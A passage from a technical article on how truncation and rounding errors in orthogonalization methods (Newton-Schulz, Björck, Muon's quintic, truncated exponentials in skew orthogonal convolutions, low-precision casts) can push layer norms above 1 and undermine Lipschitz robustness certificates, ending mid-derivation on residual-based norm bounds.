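A wrong guess for the lower end a does not endanger a certificate, because it cannot push singular values above 1 + ε. The polynomial is still positive and increasing below a, so smaller singular values end between 0 and 1 − ε. Choosing a larger a can even reduce the overshoot, but it leaves the smallest singular values further below 1. Topollai and Choromanska (2026) prove in *Cost-Free Spectral Estimation for Adaptive Newton-Schulz in Matrix Optimizers* that, for a fixed number of rounds, the best possible error always falls as the interval narrows. As the interval shrinks to the point 1, Grishina and colleagues' cubic becomes the first-order Björck map, and the overshoot disappears.

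The table shows the largest singular value that each schedule can leave in exact arithmetic, and the product of that value over ten layers. The figures for Grishina and colleagues' published sequences are their design tolerances, and the others follow from the polynomials.

| Schedule | Largest singular value | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax cubics for 0.1 to 1, three rounds | 1.072 | 2.0 |
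| Minimax cubics for 0.1 to 1, four rounds | 1.0039 | 1.04 |
| Grishina and colleagues, five quintics | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Grishina and colleagues, nine cubics | 1.0019 | 1.02 |
| Polar Express polynomials for 0.001 to 1, five rounds | 1.11 | 2.9 |
| Polar Express polynomials for 0.001 to 1, six rounds | 1.0009 | 1.01 |
| Muon's fixed quintic, five rounds | 1.202 | 6.3 |

A network's Lipschitz constant is rarely as large as the product in the last column, but a certificate that assumes L = 1 doesn't prove that it is smaller. With ten layers from the first row, the certified radii could be twice as large as the product bound justifies.

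### Muon's quintic never settles at 1

Most of this work serves Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes each training update before subtracting it from the weights. According to Topollai and Choromanska, the developers of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have adopted it or closely related methods. Amsel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dion3*, describe the standard routine: divide the matrix by its Frobenius norm, convert it to bfloat16 and apply five quintic polynomials. Keller Jordan, who introduced Muon, found one polynomial for all five rounds by numerical search:

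p(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵.

The slope of p at zero is more than twice that of the first-order Björck map. But p(1) is 0.701, so an orthogonal matrix does not stay orthogonal. p has a fixed point at 0.868, where its slope is −1.58. A small deviation from that point changes sign and grows by about 58% in each iteration, so the singular values keep fluctuating instead of converging.

| Starting value | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
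|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0041 | 0.014 | 0.049 | 0.167 | 0.553 | 1.202 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.118 | 0.400 | 1.093 | 0.699 |
| 0.1 | 0.340 | 0.992 | 0.707 | 1.107 | 0.712 |
| 0.3 | 0.909 | 0.805 | 0.969 | 0.729 | 1.080 |
| 0.5 | 1.189 | 0.896 | 0.824 | 0.938 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.701 | 1.114 | 0.721 | 1.090 | 0.696 |

Once a singular value rises above the small range, it stays between 0.682 and 1.202. Amsel, Persson and colleagues found that the error levels off at about 0.3, however many more rounds are run.

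An optimizer can tolerate this because it uses the matrix as a step and multiplies it by a small learning rate. A singular value of 1.2 makes the step 20% too long in one direction, and the optimizer computes the next gradient at the point where the step ended. Li and Tan (2026), in *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations*, prove that training with this quintic converges under suitable conditions on the learning rate and the noise. Their proof requires a bounded step in roughly the right direction, but it does not require singular values near 1.

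*Beyond the Ideal* (Shulgin, Alrashed and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the effect of the error on training and explicitly allows steps of norm above 1. If the step differs from the exact one by at most δ, the convergence bound for training without gradient noise worsens by a factor of (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), which is 1.86 for δ = 0.3. The best learning rate shrinks by a factor of 1 + δ.

Amsel, Persson and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model with between 2 and 30 rounds of Polar Express per step, and also with the exact polar factor. Two or three rounds gave a worse model than five or six, but neither more rounds nor the exact factor improved on five or six.

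None of these arguments applies to a certified layer, because the layer's matrix acts directly on the input, no later step corrects the matrix, and the inequality behind the certificate requires the matrix's norm to be at most 1.

### Bringing the norm back to 1

The simplest repair is to divide the finished matrix by 1 + ε. The singular values then lie between (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) and 1, so the certificate can use L = 1 again. The division also lowers the smallest singular value from 1 − ε to about 1 − 2ε. For Muon's quintic, dividing by 1.2024 changes the range of singular values from 0.682–1.202 to 0.567–1.

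A final first-order Björck step works better than division. It maps 1.202 to 0.934 and 0.682 to 0.864, and values near 1 stay near 1, so the range becomes 0.864 to 1. In general, a value ε above or below 1 ends up about 1.5ε² below 1. The step also maps any norm of at most 2 to a norm of at most 1, whereas the result of division depends on how accurate the designer's value for ε is.

In the sequence of minimax cubics for singular values between 0.1 and 1, the designer can replace the fifth cubic with the Björck step without adding matrix multiplications. The singular values then lie at most 0.000023 below 1, instead of up to 0.000012 on either side. This roughly doubles the maximum error but restores the guarantee.

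### Inputs larger than the design allows

Both repairs assume that the input's norm is at most b, the upper end of the interval. The first-order Björck map tolerates norms up to 2, but tuned polynomials have much less margin, and how they fail depends on their degree.

If power iteration underestimates the spectral norm by 5%, the largest singular value after scaling is 1.053. The cubic for singular values between 0.1 and 1 falls steeply there and maps 1.053 to 0.004. The layer's norm stays within bounds, but the cubic nearly erases the layer's strongest direction, and four more rounds are too few to restore it.

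Quintic iterations can diverge when the input is too large. The minimax quintic equals 1 + ε at the upper end of its interval and keeps rising beyond it. The first of Grishina and colleagues' five quintics has a slope of about 26 at that endpoint. It maps 1.053 to 3.73, the second maps 3.73 to about 276, and the sequence diverges. Muon's quintic diverges from any starting value above 1.264. For example, 1.3 goes to 1.53, then 5.2, then about 7,000.

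A designer who uses tuned polynomials therefore needs to divide the matrix by an upper bound on its spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is an upper bound, but it is often loose. Grishina and colleagues recommend a bound based on Gelfand's formula, the Frobenius norm of (AᵀA)ᵏ raised to the power 1/(2k). For a 1,000 × 1,000 orthogonal matrix, this bound with k = 2 is only 2.4 times the spectral norm, while the Frobenius norm is 31.6 times the spectral norm. The iteration computes the powers of AᵀA anyway, so the bound adds almost no computation.

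Rounding can also push a singular value past the end of the interval between rounds. To prevent this, Amsel, Persson and colleagues replace each polynomial p(x) with p(x/1.01), which widens the range of inputs it accepts by 1%. In the early rounds they also use polynomials that oscillate less than the optimal ones. These changes keep the iteration from diverging, but they do not bring the final norm down to 1, because rescaling a polynomial's argument does not change the height of its peaks.

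### Cutting off the exponential series

Another route to orthogonal matrices starts from a skew-symmetric matrix, one with Aᵀ = −A. Its eigenvalues have the form iθ with θ real, and its exponential,

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …,

has the eigenvalues e^(iθ), which all have modulus 1. The exponential is therefore orthogonal, but a program has to stop the series somewhere.

A skew-symmetric matrix has an orthonormal set of complex eigenvectors, and every partial sum of the series shares them. The singular values of a partial sum are therefore the moduli of the same sum evaluated at iθ. Stopping after A, for example, gives 1 + iθ, whose squared modulus is 1 + θ². Stopping after A² gives

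(1 − θ²/2)² + θ² = 1 + θ⁴/4,

because the terms in θ² cancel. The table continues the calculation. Its last column gives the largest norm for |θ| up to 2.1, a limit that comes from the convolution layers described below.

| Highest power | Terms | Squared modulus | At most 1 for | Largest norm, \|θ\| ≤ 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 + θ² | θ = 0 only | 2.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 + θ⁴/4 | θ = 0 only | 2.42 |
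| 3 | 4 | 1 − θ⁴/12 + θ⁶/36 | \|θ\| ≤ √3 ≈ 1.73 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 − θ⁶/72 + θ⁸/576 | \|θ\| ≤ √8 ≈ 2.83 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 + θ⁶/360 − θ⁸/960 + θ¹⁰/14400 | θ = 0, and \|θ\| from 1.86 to 3.40 | 1.0047 |
| 11 | 12 | 1 − 2θ¹²/12! + … | \|θ\| ≤ 1.70, but not from there to 2.1 | 1.0000055 |
| 12 | 13 | 1 − θ¹⁴/(7 · 12!) + … | all \|θ\| ≤ 2.1 | 1 |

For small θ, series that stop at power 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 or 10 stretch vectors, and those that stop at power 3, 4, 7, 8, 11 or 12 shrink them, a pattern that repeats every four powers. Adding a term always brings the sum closer to the exponential when θ is small, but it can also move the norm from below 1, which is safe, to above 1, as going from power 4 to power 5 does.

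A truncated series that doesn't push the norm above 1 can still shrink some directions. With five terms and θ = 1.8, the squared modulus is 0.719, so the layer shrinks the corresponding direction by 15%.

### Skew orthogonal convolutions

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, use the exponential series to build orthogonal convolution layers (SOC). They take an unconstrained kernel and subtract a copy with its positions flipped and its input and output channels exchanged, which makes the matrix J of the resulting convolution skew-symmetric. To apply exp(J) to an image, they convolve the image repeatedly with the resulting kernel, divide each result by the matching factorial and add up the results. On a 40-layer network, SOC certified 54.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 36/255, compared with 38.9% for the block convolutions (BCOP) of Li and colleagues, and took about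 half as long to train.

In "Skew Orthogonal Convolutions", Singla and Feizi prove that keeping k terms of the series leaves an error of at most ‖J‖ᵏ/k!, so the norm of J has to stay small. They divide the kernel by a quantity that guarantees ‖J‖ ≤ 3 for a 3 × 3 kernel, then multiply it by 0.7, so that ‖J‖ ≤ 2.1. The largest norm they measured in their trained networks was just below 1.8. They use six terms in training, for speed, and twelve in evaluation. With twelve terms and ‖J‖ = 1.8, the error bound is 1.8¹²/12!, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. Their certificate is the margin divided by √2, with no correction for truncation error.

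The error bound measures the distance to exp(J) and does not distinguish stretching from shrinking. It also includes any error in the angle of rotation, though a small error there does not invalidate a certificate. For the six terms used in training, the bound at ‖J‖ = 2.1 is 0.12, while the norm exceeds 1 by at most 0.0047, at θ = 1.59. The product of the norms of forty such layers could still reach 1.21, so a certificate computed with the training setting and L = 1 could overstate the radius by up to a fifth.

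With twelve terms, the layer's norm is slightly below 1 for |θ| up to 1.70 and slightly above 1 beyond that. The norm exceeds 1 by 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ at 1.8 and by 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ at the guaranteed limit of 2.1. Over forty layers, the excess at 2.1 compounds to 0.02%, which changes a radius of 0.141 by about 0.00003. In exact arithmetic, the missing correction could matter only for an image whose margin is almost exactly at the threshold.

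A thirteenth term would remove even that excess over 1. For every |θ| up to 2.1, the thirteen-term sum has modulus at most 1 and shrinks vectors by at most about two parts in a million. With this one extra convolution per layer, L = 1 would be a valid Lipschitz bound for the truncated layer in exact arithmetic.

Later versions of the layer keep the truncation. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) speeds up the gradient computation and approximates the exponential with the same finite number of terms in the forward and backward passes. Boissin and colleagues compute the truncated series once, as a single explicit kernel, instead of repeating the convolutions for every input. The truncation error stays the same, but with twelve terms a 3 × 3 kernel grows to 23 × 23. Standard convolution software is much less efficient at that size, which limits the speedup.

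### Drift over many small updates

SOC computes its orthogonal layer afresh from unconstrained parameters, so the truncation error does not build up during training. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid that repeated computation by storing the orthogonal matrix X itself. Each training step multiplies it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix A:

X ← X · exp(A).

The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so in principle X stays orthogonal. This made training efficient enough for networks of up to two billion parameters, which certified 41.2% of ImageNet images at radius 36/255.

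A contains the learning rate as a factor, so it is often small, and a few terms of the series are then accurate enough. Hu and colleagues choose the number of terms based on the Frobenius norm of A.

| Frobenius norm of A | Last term kept | Largest effect of one update on a vector's length |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | A²/2 | grows by 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | A³/6 | shrinks by 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.25 to 1 | A⁴/24 | shrinks by 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
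| 1 or more | full exponential | none |

The last column follows from the squared moduli above. The eigenvalues of a real skew-symmetric matrix come in pairs, iθ and −iθ, so its Frobenius norm is at least √2 · |θ|. If the Frobenius norm is below 0.05, then |θ| is below 0.0354 and the factor √(1 + θ⁴/4) is at most 1 + 2.0 × 10⁻⁷. Only the branch for the smallest updates stretches vectors, and it never shrinks them, so its errors cannot cancel.

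If 5,000 consecutive updates all came close to the limit of 0.05 and all stretched X in the same direction, the norm of X would reach 1.001. Each block of the network applies one orthogonal matrix, its transpose and a second orthogonal matrix, so a network of 32 blocks has 96 such factors, and the norm of their product could reach 1.10. Training is unlikely to approach this worst case because the growth depends on the fourth power of θ, so updates with a Frobenius norm of 0.01 produce 625 times less growth.

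The calculation also needs A to be exactly skew-symmetric. Hu and colleagues' update formula ensures this by taking the skew-symmetric part of a matrix, but their pseudocode omits that step. Any symmetric part left in A would change lengths in proportion to its size instead of to a fourth power, so implementations based on the pseudocode should restore the step.

### Lookahead and re-projection

Two devices limit the drift. The first is a version of the Lookahead optimizer, which every K steps returns to the matrix from K steps earlier and applies half the sum of the intervening updates in a single multiplication. Hu and colleagues introduced it to stabilize training, but it also discards most of the truncated factors. With K = 10, only about 500 factors accumulate in 5,000 steps, and in the worst case above, the product over 96 factors falls from 1.10 to 1.01.

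The other device is a re-projection once per epoch (one pass through the training data). The program replaces X with its polar factor, computed by singular value decomposition. The pseudocode does this one step before the end of each epoch, so if training runs for whole epochs, the returned matrices carry at most one truncated update, and the accumulated drift affects only networks saved mid-epoch.

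Using a network with 256 million parameters, Hu and colleagues tested what each device contributes by leaving it out. The table gives percentages of CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training method | Correct | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both devices | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| No re-projection | 84.8 | 72.3 | 57.2 | 42.0 |
| No Lookahead | 84.4 | 72.4 | 57.8 | 42.7 |

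Both devices help by about a percentage point. But certified accuracy is a poor way to detect a norm above 1. If a matrix stretches its input, the margins grow, and a certifier that assumes L = 1 certifies more images, some of them wrongly. Shrinkage lowers both the margins and the certified accuracy, so it could explain the small losses in the second row, but so could worse training. Only the singular values of the finished matrices could show whether any norm exceeded 1.

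There are faster ways to re-project than a singular value decomposition, which would be too slow to run at every step. Grishina and colleagues trained an image classifier with orthogonality constraints by adding each update to the matrix and then applying a single minimax cubic. An epoch took 45 seconds, compared with 62 for the standard QR decomposition and 35 with no constraint. In a certified network, that cubic would leave norms slightly above 1, but a first-order Björck step could replace it. Starting from a norm of 1.001, one step uses two matrix multiplications and brings the norm to about 0.0000015 below 1.

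Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16 and count this among their method's advantages, because LiResNet, an earlier certified network that estimates its layers' norms by power iteration, occasionally overflowed in that format. But the unit roundoff of bfloat16 is 0.0039, about 20,000 times the largest growth that truncation can cause in one step. If the program stores the matrices in bfloat16, rounding their entries affects the norm far more than truncating the series.

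## Rounding error in the orthogonalized weights

In exact arithmetic, each orthogonalization round brings a weight matrix closer to orthogonal. Topollai and Choromanska calculated the remaining error by applying the polynomials to lists of singular values instead of to matrices. For one group of matrices from a language model, ten rounds of the best-matched quintics left an average error of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A program that stores the matrix in float64 cannot reach an error this small, because the unit roundoff is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. In practice, the error falls for a few rounds and then levels off at a value set by the number format.

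### Where the error stops falling

Each entry of a product of two n × n matrices is a sum of n terms, and the hardware rounds as it multiplies and adds. *Reduced and Mixed-Precision Block Householder QR Factorization* (2026) gives the standard bound that k successive roundings cause a relative error of at most ku/(1 − ku) if ku < 1, where u is the unit roundoff of the number format. An entry can therefore be wrong by about n·u times the sum of its terms' absolute values. For n = 1,024, n·u is 0.00006 in float32 and 0.5 in float16. In bfloat16 it is 4, so the bound does not apply. Graphics processors usually add in float32 even when the inputs have 16 bits, so only the inputs and the finished sums are rounded to 16 bits.

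Rounding errors in individual entries can also reinforce each other across the matrix. *Three mixed-precision preconditioners for CholeskyQR* (2026) uses worst-case bounds of order n²u for the norm of the whole error, but real errors have mixed signs and mostly cancel.

The residual reaches a floor because each Björck round adds a rounding error. In exact arithmetic, a first-order round turns a residual E into −¾E² + ¼E³, an identity that *Iterative Refinement of Schur decompositions* (2022) also uses. The table follows a direction in which the residual starts at −0.1, assuming a rounding error of 10⁻⁶ per round.

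| Round | Size of residual, exact arithmetic | Size of residual, with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |
| 2 | 0.000045 | 0.000046 |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |

Each round roughly squares the residual it receives, which removes the rounding errors of earlier rounds. Only the last round's error remains, so extra rounds take time but don't increase the error. With the shorter step β = 0.25, a round only halves the earlier errors, and the accumulated error can reach twice the floor.

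The floor is usually much lower than the worst-case bounds. In *Backward Stability of Iterations for Computing the Polar Decomposition*, Nakatsukasa and Higham (2012) orthogonalized 105 test matrices of up to 250 × 250 in float64, using a method built on QR factorizations. The root-mean-square eigenvalue of the residual was at most 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵, and one Newton–Schulz iteration then reduced it to at most 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. That is about 5u, whereas n·u is 250u for the largest matrices. If the error scales with u, the floor in float32 is a few times 10⁻⁷, and somewhat higher for wider matrices.

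### The norm is at most 1 plus the floor

In exact arithmetic, if a matrix has norm at most 2, a first-order round leaves it with norm at most 1. The program stores the result plus a rounding error F, so the norm of the stored matrix is at most 1 + ‖F‖. This is well below 2, so the same bound holds after the next round, with F now that round's rounding error, and the excess cannot build up.

Unlike truncation error, rounding error can move singular values up or down, and after convergence it is much larger than truncation error. Rounding scatters the 1,024 singular values of a width-1,024 layer around 1, and some almost certainly exceed 1. Even a fully converged layer is therefore not exactly 1-Lipschitz, and the proof with L = 1 no longer applies. In float32 the excess is probably below one part in a million per layer, which is too small to affect any certificate unless its margin is almost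 exactly at the threshold.

### What numerical analysis proves

A polar decomposition writes a matrix A as UH, where the polar factor U is orthogonal and H is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Nakatsukasa and Higham call an algorithm backward stable if the product of its computed factors is within rounding error of A, and each factor is within rounding error of a matrix with the properties above. They do not require the computed U to be exactly orthogonal, because a program that stores U as a single matrix cannot be expected to achieve this.

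Nakatsukasa and Higham proved that an iteration is backward stable under two conditions. First, the computed result of each round must be close to the exact result for a slightly perturbed input. Second, no round may shrink a singular value much relative to the largest one. If a large singular value shrinks to the level of the rounding errors, those errors corrupt its direction, and later rounds enlarge the value back to 1 along the corrupted direction.

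Newton–Schulz meets both conditions if the starting norm is safely below √3. It fails the second if the norm is close to √3, because the cubic maps √3 − δ to about 3δ. Nakatsukasa and Higham tested this on 3 × 3 matrices with singular values 1, √3 − δ and √3 − δ. The table gives the relative errors in reproducing A.

| δ | Error without scaling | Rounds | Error after dividing by the norm | Rounds |
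|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 |
| 10⁻² | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 15 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 32 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 61 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7 |

Dividing A by its spectral norm, or by an upper bound on it, avoids the problem. Without this scaling, the iteration can lose accuracy and converge to the polar factor of some matrix other than A. This does not endanger the certificate, because the result is still nearly orthogonal.

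Designing a polynomial for speed can make it fail the second condition. Nakatsukasa and Higham found that rescaling the matrix before each round for the fastest convergence is unstable when the singular values are widely spread, because it moves the norm close to √3. The minimax cubic for singular values between 0.001 and 1 has an equivalent effect. It maps 1 to 0.005 and some smaller values to 1.995, so the largest singular value shrinks by a factor of 385 relative to the new maximum. Chen and Chow (2014) used the same theorem to justify a less aggressive scaling that is stable and roughly halves the number of rounds.

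The theorem also covers Newton's iteration, if the program inverts matrices accurately, and the QR-based method from the experiment above, if it reorders rows and columns suitably. According to *PolarGrad* (2025), no one has yet proved that a related method, ZOLO-PD, is stable, though experiments suggest that it is.

### Measurements in short formats

Most of the recent measurements come from work on the Muon optimizer, which tolerates large errors. *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?* (2026) compared five cubic rounds in bfloat16 and in float32 on a matrix with singular values from 10⁻⁵ to 1. The two formats gave similar output singular values for inputs above 0.007, the range the method is meant to handle. *Hierarchical Muon* (2026) changed only the format of the matrix products inside five Newton–Schulz rounds at width 1,024. Neither bfloat16 nor an 8-bit format measurably changed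 how well the optimizer did its task compared with float64. Both results are encouraging for training, but a certificate's validity depends on whether the norm is 1.000 or 1.005, and neither comparison was designed to determine that.

Rounding can cause much larger errors when a program rearranges the iteration. In *Dion3*, Amsel and colleagues studied a version that forms XXᵀ once, iterates towards its inverse square root and multiplies by X only at the end. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same output as the standard iteration. They ran it on a 128 × 512 matrix with a classical quintic. In float64 it behaved as predicted, but in bfloat16 singular values above 1 appeared by the seventh step, the iteration diverged in the eighth, and by the tenth it returned infinities.

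The main cause was that rounding turned some near-zero eigenvalues of XXᵀ slightly negative, down to about −0.0004, which cannot happen in exact arithmetic. Each round multiplies such an eigenvalue by at least (15/8)², or about 3.5, so it reaches −1 within about seven rounds. Amsel and colleagues confirmed the cause by running everything in float64 except for one rounding of XXᵀ to bfloat16, and that rounding alone made the iteration diverge. Their remedy for Muon is to multiply out after two rounds and form XXᵀ again from the result.

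The orthogonal convolution method LOT also forms VᵀV only once, so it has the same weakness. A small negative eigenvalue of its product ZY grows by a factor of 2.25 per round. Starting from −0.0004, it would reach −1 in about ten rounds. In float32 the starting error is about 65,000 times smaller, so reaching −1 would take roughly fourteen more rounds. Björck's iteration avoids the problem because it recomputes AᵀA in every round.

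The form of the update also affects rounding error. Amsel and colleagues found that adding a multiple of the identity to a matrix before rounding it is less stable than handling that term separately in float32. The same applies to Björck's update. Suppose all singular values of A are 0.997 and the program stores the factor (3I − AᵀA)/2 in bfloat16. Its diagonal entries are 1.003, which round to 1, so the iteration stops improving A. Computing A + ½A(I − AᵀA) instead keeps the small correction, as long as the program holds A and the sum in a higher-precision format.

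*Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026) tested the version of the Newton–Schulz iteration that computes a matrix inverse, using bfloat16, float32 and float64. It found that extra rounds may not improve the result and that rounding error can make the iteration diverge.

### Casting finished weights to a shorter format

Designers often train in float32 and deploy in a 16-bit format. This cast happens after the orthogonalization, so no iteration corrects its error.

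Rounding changes each entry by at most u times its size, where u is the unit roundoff. An n × n orthogonal matrix has Frobenius norm √n, so the change has Frobenius norm at most u√n. The spectral norm of the change is no larger, so the cast matrix has spectral norm at most 1 + u√n. For width 1,024 in bfloat16, u√n is 0.0039 × 32, or 0.125.

Coming near this limit would require almost every entry to round by the maximum amount and all the errors to reinforce each other in one direction. If the errors are independent, the typical relative error of an entry is about 0.4u, or 0.0015. Random-matrix theory then predicts that the norm rises by about √2 times that, or 0.002, whatever the width. This estimate cannot support a certificate, because patterns in a trained matrix's entries can make their rounding errors reinforce each other.

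| Format, width 1,024 | Worst-case increase in norm | Estimated increase | Ten layers, worst case | Ten layers, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.0000019 | 0.00000003 | 1.00002 | 1.0000003 |
| float16 | 0.016 | 0.0003 | 1.17 | 1.003 |
| bfloat16 | 0.125 | 0.002 | 3.2 | 1.02 |

The certificate for ten layers would be useless under one of the two bfloat16 figures and nearly unchanged under the other. The designer can settle the question by bounding the norm of the cast matrix itself, since its entries are known exactly. Float16 is the better 16-bit choice for weights, because the entries of an orthogonal matrix are at most 1 in magnitude and do not need bfloat16's wide range. Amsel and colleagues prefer it inside Newton–Schulz for the same reason.

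Orthogonalizing again after the cast helps only if the result stays in a higher-precision format. *Mixed-precision algorithms for solving the Sylvester matrix equation* (2025) describes the same problem for factors computed in low precision, which are orthogonal only to that precision. One of its two remedies is to re-orthonormalize the factors in high precision. For singular values within 0.002 of 1, two first-order iterations in float64 reduce the error to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Casting the result back to bfloat16 would return the error to about its original size.

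### Closed-form methods round too

Boissin and colleagues' library also offers orthogonalization by the Cayley transform, QR factorization and Cholesky factorization. These methods have no truncation error, but the computer still rounds every operation, so the resulting singular values can be above or below 1.

- The Cayley transform, (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) with A skew-symmetric, requires solving a linear system. The eigenvalues of I − A have the form 1 − iθ, so none is smaller than 1 in modulus, and the system is well conditioned unless A is large.
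- QR factorization by Householder reflections gives a matrix that is orthogonal to about the working precision, even when the original matrix is nearly singular.
- The Cholesky method factors AAᵀ and multiplies A by the inverse of the factor. Forming AAᵀ squares the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, so the residual can be about κ²u. With κ = 1,000 in float32, that is 0.06.

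One first-order Björck iteration after any of these methods reduces a moderate residual to the rounding-error floor or close to it, though a residual of 0.06 needs three iterations. The singular value decomposition that Hu and colleagues run once per epoch in LipNeXt is also exact only up to rounding.

Nakatsukasa and Higham mention keeping the matrix as a product of reflections as one way to avoid the error floor. A reflection I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv) is exactly orthogonal for any nonzero vector v, including a rounded one. A network that stores only the vectors therefore represents an exactly orthogonal matrix, and rounding error arises only when the network applies the reflections to an input. This method is slower, since a full matrix of width 1,024 can need about a thousand reflections in sequence.

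### Producing and storing the final matrix

A designer can train in low precision and run the last orthogonalization in float64, so the training precision need not limit the accuracy of the finished weights. At width 1,024, thirty first-order iterations take about 130 billion operations, or 2 milliseconds at the H100's peak float64 rate. Rounding the result once to float32 probably leaves a smaller error than iterating in float32.

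A program that nominally runs in float32 may use TF32 for its matrix products, which rounds the inputs to 11 significant digits. PyTorch has separate TF32 switches for matrix products and convolutions, and the default for matrix products changed in version 1.12. Using TF32 in an orthogonalization could raise the error in the singular values to about 0.0003, as estimated for casting to 11 digits. That would exceed the strictest tolerance in Boissin and colleagues' tests, 0.0001, but not the loosest, 0.005. During inference, TF32 rounds the stored weights again each time the network uses them, so the network multiplies its input by the rounded matrix. The designer should therefore set the switches explicitly and compute the residual of the exported weights in float64.

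The simplest rule for the number of rounds is to continue until the residual stops falling. A fixed tolerance has to be above the rounding floor. At width 1,024 in float32, rounding the entries alone can change the matrix by up to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the Frobenius norm, so a program that runs until the change is below 10⁻⁷ may never stop on its own.

Some programs save only the unconstrained parameters and orthogonalize them whenever they load the network. Another device may then compute a different matrix because it adds the terms of a product in a different order, uses TF32 or calls a different kernel (multiplication routine). In one stress test, Amsel and colleagues saw an instability with their kernels for symmetric matrices. It disappeared with ordinary kernels, which evaluate the same formula.

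The two matrices can differ by much more than the floor. By Nakatsukasa and Higham's theorem, the computed polar factor can differ from the exact one by roughly the rounding error times κ. With κ = 3,000 in float32, that is about 0.0002, even if both devices produce matrices that are orthogonal to within 10⁻⁶. The extreme case is a singular value of exactly zero, because rounding usually makes it slightly positive and later iterations increase it towards 1 in a direction that depends only on rounding.

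Such a difference changes the scores. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has length 28, so a change of 0.0002 in one matrix can move the margin by up to √2 × 0.0002 × 28, or 0.008. Certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of only 0.2. An input certified correctly on one device may not be certifiable on the other, even if both networks have norm at most 1.

The certificate should therefore cover the deployed weights, not the formula that produced them. The designer should orthogonalize once, cast to the final format, store the matrices, and compute both the norm bounds and the margins from them. Any later conversion, such as a compiler's switch from float32 to float16, changes the deployed weights, so the bounds and margins must be recomputed.

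## Bounding a layer's true norm from above

A designer knows every entry of the stored weight matrix exactly but can only approximate its spectral norm, because no finite formula gives the singular values of a general large matrix. An approximation is safe to use in a certificate if it is guaranteed to be at least as large as the true norm. It should also not be much larger, because the overestimates multiply across layers.

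### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

The usual estimate comes from power iteration.

1. Draw a random vector u and divide it by its length.
2. Replace u with WᵀWu and divide by the length again. Repeat this step for a chosen number of rounds.
3. Return ‖Wu‖.

Each round multiplies the part of u along each principal direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The direction with the largest singular value gradually dominates, so ‖Wu‖ tends to the spectral norm. The spectral norm is the maximum of ‖Wu‖ over all unit vectors u, so in exact arithmetic the estimate never exceeds it, however many rounds the program runs.

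The starting vector also matters, because the iteration never finds the strongest direction if it starts perpendicular to it. For the matrix with singular values 1.1 and 0.9, a start along the weaker direction returns 0.9 every time. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, reject power iteration for both reasons. They also found a certifier that an attacker could mislead through its norm estimate. A random start is almost never exactly perpendicular, but it can be close enough to delay convergence.

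In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues ran power iteration on 100 random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices. On average, the estimate was 3.3% too low after 10 rounds, 0.14% too low after 100 and 0.0002% too low after 1,000. Some runs took 5,000 rounds to converge fully.

Power iteration converges slowly when the largest singular values are close together, as they are in a nearly orthogonal matrix. Suppose rounding to bfloat16 leaves a layer of width 1,024 with singular values between about 0.998 and 1.002. For a random unit vector u, ‖Wu‖ is close to 1.000 because it averages over all directions. The directions that W stretches most begin to stand out only after more than a hundred rounds. Before then, the error in the estimate is small, but large enough to hide the excess over 1 that the designer is looking for.

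Some published certificates depend on such an estimate. The convex potential layer in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) computes x − (2/‖W‖²)Wᵀσ(Wx + b), where σ is the activation. The proof that this layer is 1-Lipschitz requires the ‖W‖ in the formula to be at least the true norm. Meunier and colleagues run one round of power iteration per training step and 100 rounds before certifying. They avoid looser upper bounds because these would make the layer shrink its input too much. If 100 rounds left the estimate 0.14% too low, as they did on average for the random matrices above, the layer could stretch a vector by a factor of 2/0.9986² − 1, or 1.0056.

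Power iteration can also make a theoretically valid upper bound come out too low. Singla and Feizi bound a convolution's norm by the smallest of four matrix norms, which they compute by power iteration. For one layer of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, Delattre and colleagues obtained 2.03 this way, while a longer power iteration on the layer itself gave 2.05. Power iteration approaches a norm from below, so the layer's true norm is at least 2.05, up to rounding, and the computed bound of 2.03 is too low.

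### The residual bounds every singular value

For a nearly orthogonal matrix, the orthogonality residual E = WᵀW − I gives an upper bound with a single matrix product. For any vector x of length 1,

‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = 1 + xᵀEx,

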